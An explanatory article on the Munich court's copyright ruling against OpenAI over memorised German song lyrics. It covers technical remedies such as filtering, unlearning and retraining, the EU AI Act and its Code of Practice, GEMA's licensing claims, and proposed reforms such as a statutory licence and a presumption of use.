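Removing duplicates from training data is the cheapest precaution against memorisation. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) cites research linking memorisation to both model size and repetition, so a larger model may memorise lyrics that a smaller one trained on the same dataset did not. Fans also type lyrics from memory, with different spellings and line breaks, so a program that removes only identical copies will leave many versions of a chorus in the dataset.

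An output filter compares an answer with a list of protected texts before the user sees it. It must also recognise altered versions, because the court asks whether the original elements of a lyric are recognisable. ChatGPT spelled "gehn" three different ways when it repeated the chorus of "Es schneit", which might defeat a simple filter. A new filter also does not delete lyrics from chats OpenAI has already saved for its users.

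If a developer uses filters to stop a model from ever reciting memorised text, the copy in the model is still unlawful in the court's view, but outsiders will find it very hard to prove that the copy exists. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to hide memorised text as well as to remove it.

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters to make it less likely to output particular material. Scharrenberg and Sun tested one such method on Llama 3.2 models that they had first trained on translated historical Dutch literature. The models' output became substantially less similar to the books, but traces of their style remained. Those traces would matter little to GEMA, because copyright does not protect style as such.

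Earlier research is more worrying for a developer because it shows that indirect prompts can still bring out material supposedly removed from a model, and that the standard tests tend to overestimate how much has been removed. A court would also need to decide how improbable a lyric must become before the model no longer contains a copy, and the Munich judgment gives no figure.

Retraining without the lyrics is the most reliable method. The developer has to search the training data for the words themselves, because a chorus may appear in a concert review or a forum post as well as on a lyrics website. If retraining takes six months and new claims arrive every week, the developer can remove the texts from its next model, but on the court's view the current one keeps infringing until then. This delay is the most persuasive part of OpenAI's warning about leaving Germany, although a case about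 nine songs illustrated it poorly.

### What the AI Act adds

Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU needs a copyright policy, even if it trained the model elsewhere. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, has enforcement powers from August 2026. The AI Office checks whether a provider has an adequate policy, but does not decide whether a model has copied a particular song.

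The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter on copyright. Providers that sign it promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and to follow other suitable machine-readable standards. The chapter is also meant to reduce the risk that systems built on a model produce infringing outputs.

The Code's commitments cover data collection and the system's outputs, but the Munich court objected mainly to the lyrics stored in the model itself. A provider could fully comply with the commitments and still have "36 Grad" in its model's parameters. The Code is also voluntary, and the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that some providers have not signed it, particularly the copyright chapter.

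According to the European Commission, the summary of training data that providers must publish should name the crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A lyricist may learn that a lyrics website was in the data, but not which songs the site contained at the time. The Commission recommends that providers answer requests about individual domains, but they do not have to.

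A proposed register of opt-outs would make it easier for lyricists to reserve their rights. The European Commission is completing a study of a system that would recognise works by a digital fingerprint of their content. Reinhard Mey could then reserve his rights in "Über den Wolken" once, and a developer could find the reservation even if the lyric came from a website Mey doesn't control. That would largely solve the problem of where a rightsholder must declare an opt-out, but it wouldn't help with lyrics already in a model.

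### What GEMA wants to license

A developer could in principle get all the rights it needs for the nine lyrics from GEMA. GEMA's agreements with the lyricists cover training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), use of the texts as context for an answer, and outputs, including those of AI search engines (paragraph 148).

The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA seeks fees for training, for outputs and for what users later do with those outputs, such as publishing them. After the ruling, GEMA's *Europe’s first landmark ruling on AI* said that OpenAI should have acquired the rights to the lyrics for both "training and operating ChatGPT".

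The judgment supports GEMA's claim about operating ChatGPT but only partly supports its claim about training, because the court accepted that a developer may copy works for analysis without paying. GEMA can demand a fee for training if the model memorises the text or if one of the conditions of the text-and-data-mining exception isn't met, for instance because the rightsholder validly opted out. A developer whose model retained no protected lyrics might owe GEMA nothing.

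Even so, many developers may prefer to pay for a licence. They cannot be sure in advance what a model will memorise, and a licence that covers memorised copies would remove the legal risk for GEMA's repertoire. It would not cover the novels, newspaper articles and blog posts in the same dataset, because GEMA does not represent their authors.

### Proposals to change the law

In paragraph 209, the Munich judges mentioned a paid exception for training, which lawyers call a statutory licence. German law already has something similar for private copying. People may copy music for themselves without asking permission, and manufacturers and importers of devices and storage media pay a levy that collecting societies distribute.

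A statutory licence for AI would give developers legal certainty and bring some money to authors who have no power to negotiate. Its main drawback would be that authors lose control over the use of their work. Herbert Grönemeyer, for example, could no longer refuse to have "Männer" in a language model. The law would also have to cover copies in the finished model. If it permitted only copies "for training", courts would face the same argument about memorisation again. Germany could not introduce such an exception alone, because EU law contains a closed list of the exceptions that member states may adopt.

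In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution is not binding, and the Commission describes it as a call for voluntary licensing, more transparency and fair pay.

The European Parliament wants EU copyright rules to apply to every provider that offers its services in the EU, even if the training took place elsewhere. Such a rule would have mattered in a case like GEMA's. It would make training in Virginia much less useful for avoiding EU copyright rules. It would also be a large change, since copyright normally applies country by country.

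The other idea is a rebuttable presumption that a provider used the claimant's work, which courts would apply under certain conditions if the provider did not fully disclose its training data. GEMA did not need this, because OpenAI had admitted using the lyrics. The presumption would make it much easier for other claimants to establish use, but it would not establish that the model had memorised their work. On the Munich court's reading, a developer found to have used a work could still rely on the mining exception for the training data. The claimant would still have to prove what the model contains, which a good output filter makes difficult.

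The Commission has promised less than Parliament wanted. Its review of the 2019 directive will cover the mining exceptions, and it will "explore the need" for measures that make licensing easier. It has not committed to a statutory licence or a presumption of use.

### Predictions and early evidence

The Munich ruling gives lyricists a fairly clear right against memorised copies, but developers still cannot know in advance which texts a model will memorise. This could lead to the same disagreement as the European Parliament's resolution on generative AI, where both sides said they wanted legal certainty. After the vote in March, Axel Voss, who had drafted the resolution, said that clear rules would tell developers which content they may use and how to license it. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe replied that Parliament had itself "created legal uncertainty", according to The Brussels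 Times' *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI, says European Parliament*.

OpenAI's prediction that it might have to leave Germany supported its argument against the injunction. GEMA also has an interest in presenting the ruling as requiring licenses for training in general. Neither claim is good evidence of what developers will do.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 in Germany months before the hearing, so the clearest product change in the court record was not an effect of the judgment. A better test of the judgment's effect would be whether OpenAI's newer models still contain the nine lyrics. Anyone can try GEMA's questions on them with online search switched off, but a refusal might only mean that a filter blocked the lyrics.
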